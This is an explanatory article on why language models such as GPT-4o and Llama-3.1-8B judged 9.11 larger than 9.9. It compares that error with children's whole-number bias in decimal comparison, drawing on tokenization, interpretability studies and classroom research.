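# Arithmetic errors in language models and human misconceptions about number

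## How people and language models read numbers, and how their errors can be compared

Language models are programs that learn, from very large amounts of text, to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The models pick up arithmetic along the way, and some of their mistakes in it follow patterns. The best known concerns the decimals 9.9 and 9.11. In July 2024 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's model all answered that 9.11 was the larger, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). The question came out of a Chinese television singing contest, in which one singer took 13.8% of the online vote, another took 13.11%, and some viewers mocked the ranking because they held 13.11 to be the larger number. Later models get the famous pair right, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among them in an undated poll, Opper's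 *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*

Schoolchildren make a mistake that looks much the same. Roell, Viarouge and colleagues (2017), in *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children*, describe pupils who take 1.45 to be larger than 1.5 because 45 is larger than 5. Psychologists call the tendency to apply properties of whole numbers to fractions and decimals, where they do not hold, whole-number bias. The models may have had the same problem as the children, but a shared wrong answer is weak evidence for it. Finding out whether they did requires some knowledge of decimals, of what a model does with a number, and of what researchers can observe while it does so.

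### Place value

In a decimal, each place is worth a tenth of the place to its left. So 9.9 means nine ones and nine tenths, while 9.11 means nine ones, one tenth and one hundredth. The larger number is 9.9, because it has eight more tenths and the digits to the right of the tenths place can add at most one tenth.

*Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005), a study of 3,204 Australian pupils, describes two rules that always put decimals in the right order. A pupil can compare digit by digit from the left until two digits differ, or can add zeros until both numbers have the same length and then compare them as whole numbers (9.90 against 9.11, so 90 against 11). Either rule works even for someone who doesn't know why it works. Stacey found that pupils with flawless scores on comparison were very often not expert at other decimal tasks, and might be unable to put the same numbers on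 a number line. Likewise, a model's correct answer may not show that it understands decimals.

### Tokens

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list and may be a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), tokenizers usually split 9.11 into three tokens (9, point, 11) and 9.9 into three (9, point, 9). Ni attributes the well-known error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to this split, because the model ends up comparing the last tokens, and 11 is larger than 9.

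Ni asserts this account without testing it, and it cannot be the whole explanation. The Qwen models give every digit its own token, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have single tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, among those with one-digit tokens. Yet *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8, writes that 11 is greater than 8, and picks 9.11. One printed answer cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the error can occur without a token for "11". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) supports the same conclusion with more data. It found similar patterns of results in Qwen3, which mostly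 splits numbers character by character, and Olmo3, which groups digits in threes.

Tokenization still affects how models read numbers. Measurements from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 group digits in threes from the left. Under such a scheme, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45, so the same token stands for 1,230 in one number and 12,300 in the other. The model has to work out the token's place value from what follows. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* reviews experiments in which models did better at arithmetic with one token per digit.

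### The single pass and written steps

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes each layer as adding the contributions of its attention heads and neurons to the vector. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. When the model is about to answer, a head might bring in information about the 11 from earlier in the question. A neuron, a much smaller unit, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector at one position and passes the result through a simple curve or threshold. The output is the neuron's activation, which researchers can measure or set by hand. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that could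 come next.

A language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If that token must be the answer, the model has to do all the comparing in that one pass, with nothing written down. When a model writes intermediate steps first, each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can use those steps.

Ni ran Gemini 3 with minimal and with high "thinking" on *Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of elementary number tasks. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% with high thinking. Within the normal range, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and the high setting used about 21 times as many tokens. The minimal setting still produced 169 tokens per answer on average, so this is not a comparison with a true single pass. Steps seem to help most when the procedure is long and easy to lose track of. They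 do not protect against a wrong procedure, since Qwen2.5-7B wrote its steps out in full and made its mistake in them.

### Instruments for looking inside

A neuron that becomes active whenever the second of two decimals has more digits may be a "longer number" neuron. But Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a label based on a few dozen inputs may describe only part of what the neuron does. Similarly, a researcher can see where an attention head gets its information without knowing what later layers do with it.

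A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the value of a number, from a model's vectors. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by learned weights and adds a constant. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which probes recovered features that came in with the input but played no part in the result. So a probe might recover the correct values of both 9.9 and 9.11 from a model that still says 9.11 is larger.

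Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. If the wrong answer disappears, the component was necessary for it in that model and on those inputs. Ablation does not show whether the component was sufficient to produce the error, or what it was computing. If the wrong answer remains, the component may still have contributed to it, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

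In patching, a researcher runs the model on one question, stores the output of a component, and pastes it into a run on another question. For example, a model might answer wrongly when asked which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11, but correctly when asked about 9.9 and 9.10. The researcher can copy one attention head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to 9.9, that output carried information that mattered to the choice. The result doesn't show what the information was. It could be the number of digits, the size of the final digits, or something a person would not think to name.

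Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list assumptions that a causal explanation based on patching needs. For example, the chosen components must account for every route to the answer, and the patch must not activate a route that is normally inactive. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. They picked the ten by hand, so the result can't be generalized to the field, but their logical point doesn't depend on it, because an effect on the output does not by itself identify the mechanism.

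Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time can miss an interaction between two heads. Suppose head A feeds head B, their outputs are a and b, and B normally follows A along a line, b = ma + c. Suppose the answer also depends on the product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), where a₀ is A's original value. When only A is patched, B recomputes and stays on the line, so the second factor is zero. When only B is patched, A stays at a₀, so the first factor is zero. Single-head patching therefore can't detect the product term, but patching both heads together can. This gap made little difference for one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model. When Kadu and colleagues ran the missing interventions, the second head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

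### Slips and misconceptions

*Handling Pupils' Misconceptions* (Olivier, 1989) separates pupils' errors in mathematics into slips and misconceptions. Slips are occasional, careless errors that both experts and beginners make and usually correct unprompted. A misconception is a stable wrong belief that produces the same kind of error whenever the same circumstances recur, so teachers can use it to predict a pupil's errors on new problems.

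One of Olivier's examples shows how errors from wrong rules differ from careless slips. A South African mathematics competition asked pupils for the largest of 0.62, 0.234, 0.4, 0.31 and 0.532. Only 38% chose 0.62, while 29% chose 0.532 and 25% chose 0.4, which leaves 8% for everything else. Pupils would choose 0.532 if they picked the decimal whose digits make the largest whole number, and 0.4 if they picked the shortest decimal. Careless slips would have been spread over all four wrong options.

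Such rules survive because they often work. Both always give the right answer when the decimals are the same length. Olivier quotes the French researchers Léonard and Sackur-Grisvard: "A conception that fails all the time cannot persist." A problem is congruent with a wrong rule if the rule gives the right answer, and incongruent if it doesn't. The pair 9.9 and 9.11 is incongruent for pupils who think longer decimals are larger. It is congruent for pupils who think shorter decimals are larger, so they get it right without learning that their rule is wrong. A model's success on that one pair therefore does little to show that it compares decimals correctly.

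*Number Cookbook* compares the models of 2024 to a careless student who knows the method but still gets the sum wrong, and it includes 9.11 > 9.9 among its examples. To tell whether an error is a slip like this or the result of a wrong rule, researchers can test the model on new numbers, chosen so that the suspected rule predicts which ones it will get wrong. Repeating the same question is not enough. If the software always takes the most probable next token, the model should give the same answer every time, even if the error is a fluke. If the software samples among likely tokens, a model with a wrong rule may sometimes give the right answer.

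### Four tests of likeness

A model's error can resemble a human one in four ways, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The same problems go wrong, and the same problems go right.
2. The wrong answer itself is the same.
3. One rule predicts the errors across many problems and many wordings.
4. The cause is similar, and so is the remedy.

When the task is to choose the larger of two numbers, the second test adds nothing to the first, because only one wrong answer is possible. Random guessing would also produce that answer half the time. Tasks with more possible wrong answers, like the five-option competition question, are much more informative.

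The third test needs a set of problems built for the purpose. Stacey's pupils compared 30 pairs of decimals and were sorted into eleven groups by the pattern of their answers, not their scores. A pupil who reads the digits after the point as a separate whole number should get 4.8 and 4.63 wrong, 5.736 and 5.62 right, and 4.7 and 4.08 wrong. When the pupils retook the test a semester later, after more lessons, 56% fell into the same group. For a model, the wording has to vary as well, because a rule about digits should give the same result however the question is worded. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tests whether the error in Llama-3.1-8B depends on the format of the prompt, using questions that differ in small ways, such as whether they begin with "Q:".

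Well-chosen numbers can also distinguish between rules that usually give the same answer. *Identifying distinct sources of whole number interference in children's decimal comparison*, a preprint, points out that a child may call 0.26 larger than 0.8 because it has more digits or because 26 is larger than 8. The pair 0.03 and 0.5 would separate the two rules, because a child who counts digits would pick 0.03 as larger and a child who compares 3 with 5 would pick 0.5.

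Even a perfect match in answers doesn't show that the errors have the same cause. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes two kinds of pupil who both say that 0.43 is larger than 0.5 and that 0.043 is smaller than 0.5. One kind knows about tenths and hundredths but puts too many digits in a column, reading 0.43 as 43 tenths and 0.043 as 43 hundredths. The other kind may hardly understand that the digits stand for part of a whole, and has only learned that a zero after the point makes a number small. They order decimals identically, so they pass the first three tests of likeness to each other, but they need different lessons. The first pupil has to learn that 43 tenths make four ones and three tenths, while the second has to start with what a decimal is. A child and a neural network can also match this closely for different reasons.

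The evidence about what causes errors also differs between people and models. Roell and colleagues timed 24 seventh-graders as they compared pairs of decimals. The pupils took 79 milliseconds longer on a pair like 5.644 and 5.4, where the longer decimal is larger, if they had just compared a pair like 3.453 and 3.6, where it is smaller. The researchers interpret the delay as the time pupils needed to reactivate the "more digits means larger" rule after suppressing it. On that view, pupils who answer correctly still have the wrong rule but suppress it. A model's single pass goes through the same layers whatever the numbers are, so there is no comparable delay to measure. The nearest equivalent would be one component that pushes towards the longer number and another that counteracts it, which researchers could look for using ablation and patching.

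Testing what corrects an error is an easier way to distinguish between its possible causes. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, both corrected their answers when comparing 9.11 and 9.9 once users added "in terms of numerical value". A pupil who thinks 9.11 is larger because 11 parts are more than 9 parts already takes the question to be about numerical value, so the added words should not change that pupil's answer. The report was a news item about a few conversations, but it suggests that the chatbots' errors came at least partly from how they interpreted the question.

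## Whole-number bias in children and adults who compare decimals

Children work with whole numbers for years before they meet decimals, and a whole number with more digits is always larger. According to Vamvakoussi, in *Naturally biased*, Ni and Zhou coined the term "whole number bias" in 2005 for the trouble this causes when children meet fractions. Researchers now use it for decimals as well. In *Inappropriately applying natural number properties in rational number tasks*, Van Hoof, Verschaffel and Van Dooren look for the bias in three kinds of task. The first is about size, such as choosing the larger of 0.25 and 0.7; choosing between 9.9 and 9.11 is also a size task. The second is about operations. Pupils often expect multiplication to make a number larger, but 72 × 0.99 is less than 72. The third is about density, the fact that there is always another number between two decimals such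 as 3.49 and 3.50.

### What pupils say they are doing

*Processing Probability Information in Nonnumerical Settings* (Leuders and Loibl, 2020), a study of how trainee teachers diagnose pupils, lists the three most prevalent misconceptions about comparing decimals. A pupil with the whole-number misconception treats the point as a separator between two numbers and compares the parts separately, so judges 4.125 larger than 4.7 because 125 is larger than 7. A pupil with the ignore-decimal-point misconception judges 1.328 larger than 2.45 because 1328 is larger than 245. A pupil with the shorter-is-larger misconception picks the number with fewer decimal places, so judges 2.3 larger than 2.67.

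Pupils' reasons are more varied than these labels suggest. According to the University of Melbourne, most whole-number thinkers know that 4.63 is 4 and something more. They may think of the rest as 63 parts of no particular size, a remainder of 63, or 63 of a second unit, as in an Australian Rules football score of 4 goals and 63 behinds. They will probably expect 4.10 to come after 4.9. Some look only at how many digits follow the decimal point and think that 0.021 is larger than 0.21. Others read those digits as a whole number and conclude that 0.21 and 0.0021 are equal because 0021 is 21. The same thinking leads to mistakes in addition. The National Academies cite a survey in which 68% of sixth-graders said that 4 + .3 is .7.

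Pupils who think the shorter decimal is larger often know quite a lot about place value. Some can say that 0.4 is four tenths and 0.83 is eighty-three hundredths, and that tenths are larger than hundredths. They then choose 0.4 because they consider the size of the parts but overlook how many there are. An Israeli child used this reasoning to argue that 4.45 is larger than 4.4502, pointing out that the final 2 was only ten-thousandths.

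Other pupils may confuse decimals with fractions or negative numbers. Those who think of fractions may treat the digits after the point as the denominator, so that 0.12 is something like 1/12 and 0.3456 something like 1/3456. Anita, a student in tertiary education, chose 0.20 as larger than 0.35 because she was thinking of −20 and −35. Voula, in Year 9, had to show how long 0.9 of a metre was. She stretched out an arm to the left and said it was a long way, "but in the other direction". Pupils who think of fractions or negatives in this way can be identified by asking them to compare 0.3 and 0.4, because they pick 0.3 as the larger even though both decimals have the same number of digits.

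### Four pairs that tell the misconceptions apart

The table shows what a pupil would choose as the larger number if they followed each rule without slips.

| Pair | Correct answer | Whole-number | Ignore-decimal-point | Shorter-is-larger | Which misconception the pair isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.9 | Shorter-is-larger |
| 9.4 and 9.03 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.03 (wrong) | 9.4 | Ignore-decimal-point |
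| 2.45 and 1.328 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.328 (wrong) | 2.45 | Ignore-decimal-point |
| 2.67 and 2.3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.3 (wrong) | Shorter-is-larger |

A pupil who says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may be comparing 11 with 9 or 911 with 99. Comparing 9.4 with 9.03 distinguishes these errors, because a pupil who reads the decimal parts as whole numbers will correctly choose 9.4, while one who ignores the decimal point will choose 9.03. The last digit has to be small for this to work, since both pupils would wrongly choose 9.08 over 9.4. Some pupils correctly choose 9.9 over 9.11 only because they pick the shorter decimal, and comparing 2.67 with 2.3 identifies them because they will choose 2.3.

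The pair 2.45 and 1.328 helps distinguish pupils who ignore the decimal point from those who go purely by the length of the decimal part, even though its row matches the one above it. Both groups would choose 9.03 over 9.4. But a pupil who ignores the point would choose 1.328, while most of those who go by length would presumably notice that 2 is more than 1 and choose 2.45. None of the four pairs can separate whole-number thinkers from pupils who have also learned that a zero after the point makes a number small, which requires a pair like 4.7 and 4.08.

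Real pupils make slips, so a diagnosis can only be probable. Leuders and Loibl assume that a pupil gives the answer the misconception predicts 80% of the time. They also assume that, among German pupils with one of the three misconceptions at the start of grade 5, 60% have the whole-number one, 30% ignore the point and 10% think shorter decimals are larger. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting share by the probability of the answer under that misconception, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

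Suppose one of these pupils compares 9.9 and 9.11 incorrectly. The products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which rescale to 65%, 32% and 3%. If the pupil also gets 9.4 and 9.03 wrong, and slips are independent, the figures become 33%, 66% and 1%. The second answer changes the most likely diagnosis but leaves it far from certain, so a serious test needs several pairs of each type.

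### How common the errors are at different ages

Sackur-Grisvard and Léonard worked out the first such test in France in the 1980s. Half of the children they tested in grades 4 and 5 generally used one of three wrong rules, as Baturo and Cooper (1995) report. Resnick and colleagues simplified the test in 1989 and named the rules. Their whole-number rule picks the longer decimal, their zero rule does the same unless there is a zero straight after the point, and their fraction rule picks the shorter decimal. Steinle and Stacey (2003) describe how they based a 25-pair test on that of Resnick and colleagues and analysed the answers of 1,853 students. The 30-pair version followed, and the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* gives its results by year level:

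| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pupils | 336 | 481 | 262 | 1,147 | 385 | 310 | 283 |
| Expert on the test | 4% | 24% | 31% | 48% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Longer-is-larger | 74% | 46% | 33% | 17% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Shorter-is-larger | 9% | 14% | 19% | 17% | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Other | 13% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 17% | 20% | 18% |

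The longer-is-larger row combines the whole-number misconception with related ones. It probably also includes pupils who ignore the decimal point, because they would answer the sample pairs Stacey prints exactly as whole-number thinkers do.

Most pupils grow out of whole-number bias, the error that resembles the one in language models. But shorter-is-larger thinking becomes more common until Year 6 and is almost as frequent in Year 10 as in Year 4. Stacey attributes its growth in early secondary school largely to new lessons on negative numbers, negative powers and fractions, which interfere with what pupils know about decimals. More than 10% of her Grade 8 pupils consistently got comparisons like 0.4 and 0.3 wrong. Earlier tests had left such pairs out, presumably because they seemed too easy.

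In a British survey of 15-year-olds, which Stacey also reports, 61% correctly chose the largest of 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, but only 37% correctly chose the smallest. On the second question, 34% chose 0.625, as someone who thinks shorter decimals are larger might, and 22% chose 0.5. Those who chose 0.5 presumably thought that longer decimals are larger, a mistake the first question would not reveal because the rule gives the right answer there. Together, the 22% and the 37% make 59%, close to the 61% who found the largest number. The survey team had not previously known that some pupils think longer decimals are smaller.

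Misconceptions also often last. Around 40% of the pupils in the longer-is-larger and shorter-is-larger groups were in the same group at the next test, an average of 8.3 months later, and about one in six were still in the same group after four tests. Pupils whose answers followed no known rule were more likely than most of the others to become experts by the next test. Stacey concludes that having a definite misconception is worse than being inconsistent, perhaps because inconsistent pupils are more aware that they have something to learn.

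Van Hoof and colleagues took a different approach with 1,343 Flemish pupils in grades 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. They did not sort pupils by rule, but compared accuracy on items congruent and incongruent with whole-number reasoning. Across the decimal items of all three kinds, pupils got 88.5% of the congruent and 68.1% of the incongruent ones right. The figures for fractions were almost the same. On size items, which mixed decimals and fractions, the gap closed with age:

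| Grade | Congruent size items correct | Incongruent size items correct | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.8% | 52.6% | 3.56 |
| 6 | 91.5% | 85.3% | 1.85 |
| 8 | 89.7% | 87.6% | 1.23 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 90.8% | 0.97 |
| 12 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 0.87 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer on the two kinds of item, and 1 means no bias. By that measure, the bias in judging size was gone by grade 10. Density items were much harder, and even in grade 12 pupils got only 74.0% of the incongruent ones right, against 95.8% of the congruent ones.

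The vanishing gap in size items doesn't prove that pupils have come to understand size. Pupils who think longer decimals are larger fail the incongruent items, while those who think shorter decimals are larger fail the congruent ones. When the two groups are averaged together, their errors offset each other and the gap shrinks. The Australian figures for Year 10, with 5% in one group and 8% in the other, would produce almost no gap even though 30% of the pupils are not experts.

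*Various Ways to Determine Rational Number Size*, a study of 1,262 Spanish pupils in grades 5 to 10, gives this worry some support. As whole-number reasoning declined with age, a different wrong strategy for fractions became more common. Only 6 of the study's 31 items involved decimals, so it is better evidence about fractions than about decimals.

### People who answer correctly are still slower

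Reaction times suggest that whole-number bias persists after a person knows better, which would mean it is more than a wrong belief. The 79-millisecond delay that Roell and colleagues found in seventh-graders is an example of negative priming, in which a rule is harder to use just after someone has suppressed it.

In that first experiment, the pupils had at most 2.5 seconds per pair. On incongruent pairs such as 4.5 and 4.233, they were right 88.8% of the time and took 1,159 milliseconds on average. On pairs of equal length, they were right 97.7% of the time and took 1,004 milliseconds. The researchers calculated the delay by comparing congruent pairs that followed an incongruent pair with those that followed a pair of equal length. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.79, a fairly large effect.

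In the second experiment, 37 other seventh-graders compared two decimals and then judged which of two lines was longer. They took 1,423 milliseconds to judge the lines after an incongruent pair of decimals, against 1,230 after decimals of equal length (d = 0.77), and they made more mistakes. When comparing the decimals themselves, they took about as long over congruent pairs (912 milliseconds) as over pairs of equal length (886), and were clearly slower only on incongruent pairs (1,047). This counters the objection that the first experiment's results might only reflect the difficulty of lining up decimals of different lengths.

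Adults slow down in the same way. Roell, Viarouge and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison*, tested 51 twelve-year-olds and 48 university students with an average age of 20. The university students took 937 milliseconds to answer correctly and were 94.1% accurate on pairs like 0.6 and 0.131, compared with 870 milliseconds and 98.8% on pairs of equal length. Van Hoof and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adults were equally accurate on congruent and incongruent size items but slower on the incongruent ones.

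The evidence for professional mathematicians is less clear. Roell and colleagues cite work in which experts still showed signs of the bias on various tasks with rational numbers (fractions and the decimals equal to them). Whole-number bias predicts lower accuracy on incongruent items than on congruent ones, but *Various Ways to Determine Rational Number Size* cites several studies in which experts were more accurate on the incongruent items, especially with fractions.

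After each pair of decimals in the 2019 study, participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two circles was brighter. Incongruent pairs slowed judgements of length from 802 to 828 milliseconds across both age groups. They did not slow judgements of brightness, which took 773 milliseconds after decimals of equal length and 760 after incongruent pairs. The effect on judgements of length was small, with the type of decimal pair accounting for about 5% of the variation in efficiency (a score that combines speed and accuracy) after the researchers set other factors aside. They found no reliable difference in the size of the effect between adolescents and adults.

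### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that children have to revise what they know about number. They develop a workable theory of number from counting, and when they meet decimals, they fit them into that theory without changing its assumptions. Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013), in *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, argue that pupils need to reorganize their concept of number so that fractions become a new category with its own rules.

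The best evidence for this view is that some whole-number thinkers keep their old rule and only add to it the fact about zeros after the point. In Stacey's data, about 4% of pupils in every grade up to Grade 9 answered this way. The account also explains why the error is most common just after decimals enter the curriculum. It explains less well why the university students were still slower, since they had presumably revised their concept years before.

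According to Roell and colleagues, the old rule survives as a habit that people have to inhibit. The circle judgements are good evidence against the objection that a hard question simply leaves people slower on the next one, since general tiredness or caution should have slowed those judgements too.

But the experiments included only people who could already do the task. The researchers chose seventh-graders because younger children had scored at chance on incongruent pairs, and they excluded participants who scored at chance. Their results show how competent people avoid the error, but are much less informative about why a nine-year-old makes it. A child who expects 4.10 to follow 4.9 may not know a better rule to replace the one they need to suppress.

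The difficulty may also be partly visual. 0.131 is smaller than 0.6 but takes up more space on the page, and brain areas that handle number overlap with those that handle spatial extent. The delay on lines but not on circles fits this idea. Roell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a numeral's printed length from that of its number of digits. They suggest an experiment in which the decimal with fewer digits is at least as long on the screen as the other.

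The delay on lines could also have come from a learned tendency to choose the shorter item. In the 2019 study, the shorter number was the right answer in 24 of the 36 decimal pairs with unequal lengths in each block. This tendency would have interfered when participants had to find the longer line. Whatever caused the delay, visual length can't explain the children who think 0.21 and 0.0021 are equal, or those who judge 9.11 to be smaller than 9.9 because they take shorter decimals to be larger.

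The three accounts probably fit different people. Young pupils' interviews and answer patterns suggest that they lack a concept, while the delays in twelve-year-olds and adults suggest an old habit that they usually suppress. Visual length may make that habit harder to suppress, but there is still little evidence for a separate visual effect.

### Teaching that helps

Australian schools most often teach pupils to compare decimals by adding zeros until both have the same length, but University of Melbourne researchers found that many well-taught children could do this correctly and still held a wide range of misconceptions. About 10% of the pupils who tested as experts did not do so on the next test. Many of them then made mistakes on pairs such as 4.4502 and 4.45, where a half-remembered rule fails because one number has no more digits to compare.

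Lessons about what the digits mean seem to work better. In one small trial, the teachers of four classes in Years 5 and 6 attended a one-hour session on LAB, a set of materials for teaching the meaning of decimals. Two of them then made time for a couple of lessons with it. About three months later, the number of experts in those two classes had risen from 27 to 38 out of 47 pupils, while in the other two classes it stayed at 19 out of 40. The gain is large for so little teaching, but the classes were not assigned at random, and the teachers who made time for the lessons may have differed in other ways.

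Some ordinary classroom habits allow these errors to persist. Pupils who use the whole-number rule still get the right answer when all the decimals in an exercise have the same length, so the exercise doesn't reveal their mistake. Secondary textbooks often create the same problem by asking pupils to round everything to two places. Van Hoof and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the three most widely used primary mathematics textbooks in Flanders paid almost no explicit attention to how decimals and fractions differ from whole numbers.

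If older pupils mainly struggle to suppress a habit, they may also benefit from warnings about it. Roell and colleagues cite a study in which pupils understood decimals better after seeing incorrect examples next to correct ones. They recommend training pupils to spot the tempting answer and resist it. Such training has helped adults with logical reasoning, but no one had tested it on decimals when Roell and colleagues proposed it in 2017.

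Teachers can't choose examples that expose a misconception unless they know about it, and many don't. In *Preservice teachers' knowledge of difficulties in decimal numeration*, Stacey, Helme and colleagues (2001) gave trainee primary teachers a decimal comparison test and asked them which items pupils would find hard. Only about 80% of the trainees were experts on the test themselves, and few knew that some pupils think the shorter decimal is larger.

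## Language models that say 9.11 is larger than 9.9

### The summer of 2024

According to The Star, the numbers came from the singing contest, but the test spread through posts on X by Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI. Goodside thought the error shocked people because models had by then become good at most arithmetic. Zhang (2024) reported in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* that eight of 12 popular models got the question wrong.

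Reports about individual chatbots conflict. The Star reported that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, answered correctly, but TechNode listed it among the failures. In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reported on 20 August 2024 that GPT-4o was fixed, but another tried it and still got the wrong answer. In Beebom's *Llama 3.1 vs ChatGPT 4o*, GPT-4o was right in both of its runs and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was wrong in both. One or two tries are weak evidence about a model, and the answer may also depend on which version the company was running that day.

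Some of the correct answers also avoided the difficulty. Doubao compared US$9.90 with US$9.11. Prices have two decimal places, and the extra zero makes the pair congruent, so even a pupil who compared 90 with 11 would get it right. Alibaba's Qwen ran Python code to compare the numbers. Tencent's Hunyuan subtracted 9.9 from 9.11 and got a negative result. Kimi and Baixiaoying first answered wrongly but corrected themselves when the user led them through the problem step by step.

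### How later models answer

Opper's *Which number is larger?* is an undated poll of language models, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 48 answers, 41 were correct (9.9), including those from these three models. Most of the seven wrong answers came from small or old models, but Llama 3.3 70B was wrong, while the much smaller Ministral 3B, with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), was right.

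Each model also gave a reason. These are the reasons behind the seven wrong answers:

| Model | Reason for choosing 9.11 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 is greater than 9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.11 is greater than 0.9 "digit by digit" |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.11 has a 1 in the hundredths place and 9.9 has a 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Both numbers have a 1 in the tenths place, and 9.11 has more hundredths |
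| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.11 is greater by 0.21 |
| Mistral Small | 9.11 is larger "when considering the whole number part" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond repeating the answer |

According to Opper's summary, the seven treated the decimal places as whole numbers, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly did so. GLM 4.7 Flash correctly rewrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900 but then misread the tenths digit of the second, which would be a slip in a pupil. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.21 is also odd, because 11 minus 9 is 2, whereas 0.21 is 1.11 minus 0.90. The model seems to have borrowed a one for the subtraction without accounting for it afterwards. Mistral Small contradicted itself by giving 9.9 as the larger number partway through its answer, and a second entry under the same name chose 9.9.

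The models' explanations suggest that the same wrong answer had several causes. They don't prove this, since a model can produce an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

The correct answers suggest that the question had become famous. GLM 5's answer included a note that people often compare 11 with 9 by mistake, and Kimi K2.5's included a warning against reading the numbers as software versions. A model trained on discussions of this problem could get it right and still fail on less familiar decimals. Ni tested new numbers, and the results suggest that this is not the main weakness of models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 maintained at least 90% accuracy when comparing much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. The models differed in how many digits they could handle, which is a different problem from the one with 9.11.

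Written reasoning helps if the model writes down a sound method. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) shows an answer by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model trained to reason in writing. Asked to compare 8.11 and 8.9, the model rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, compared that with 0.11 and chose 8.9. In an answer shown in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, the larger Qwen2.5-7B never added the zero. GLM 4.7 Flash added the zero but went wrong on the next line.

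The models in Opper's poll wrote out reasons, so their answers don't show how they would respond if they had to answer immediately. Research on that question mostly concerns one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024 and whose internals researchers can inspect and alter.

### Bible verses, dates and phone versions

*Monitor* (2024), by Meng, Huang and colleagues, describes one of the tools that Transluce, a research laboratory, builds for inspecting AI systems. The tool shows which neurons are active while Llama-3.1-8B handles a question, groups them by topic, and flags topics that seem out of place. When the question was whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the flagged topics included Bible verses, dates (particularly the attacks of 11 September 2001) and phone versions. In all of these contexts, 9.11 comes after 9.8.

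The team then ran 1,280 comparisons of this kind. Llama got 55% of them right, compared with 100% when both decimals had only one place.

The whole-number rule gives the wrong answer on all 1,280 pairs. A pupil who followed it without slips would score 0%, and one who slipped 20% of the time, the rate Leuders and Loibl assume, would score about 20%. Llama scored 55%, which is far above both and only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so it did not have the whole-number misconception in the way a pupil does.

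Pure guessing doesn't fit either, because a model that guessed would have scored about 50% on the one-place pairs as well. Perhaps Llama compared some pairs correctly and others by the whole-number rule. If it made no other mistakes, it used the rule on 45% of the pairs. Or perhaps every comparison involved competing tendencies towards the right and wrong answers, whose relative strength depended on the numbers. A list of the pairs Llama got wrong could distinguish these possibilities, which an average can't, because a rule that applied only to some numbers should produce a visible pattern of errors.

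When the researchers switched off the neurons for all of these topics together, accuracy rose to 77% according to the study's text, or 79% according to its table. Errors therefore fell by about half, from 45% of the comparisons to 23% or 21%. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, a later study of the same model by Gustavo Sandoval of New York University, understates this result by describing it as a 21% reduction in the error rate.

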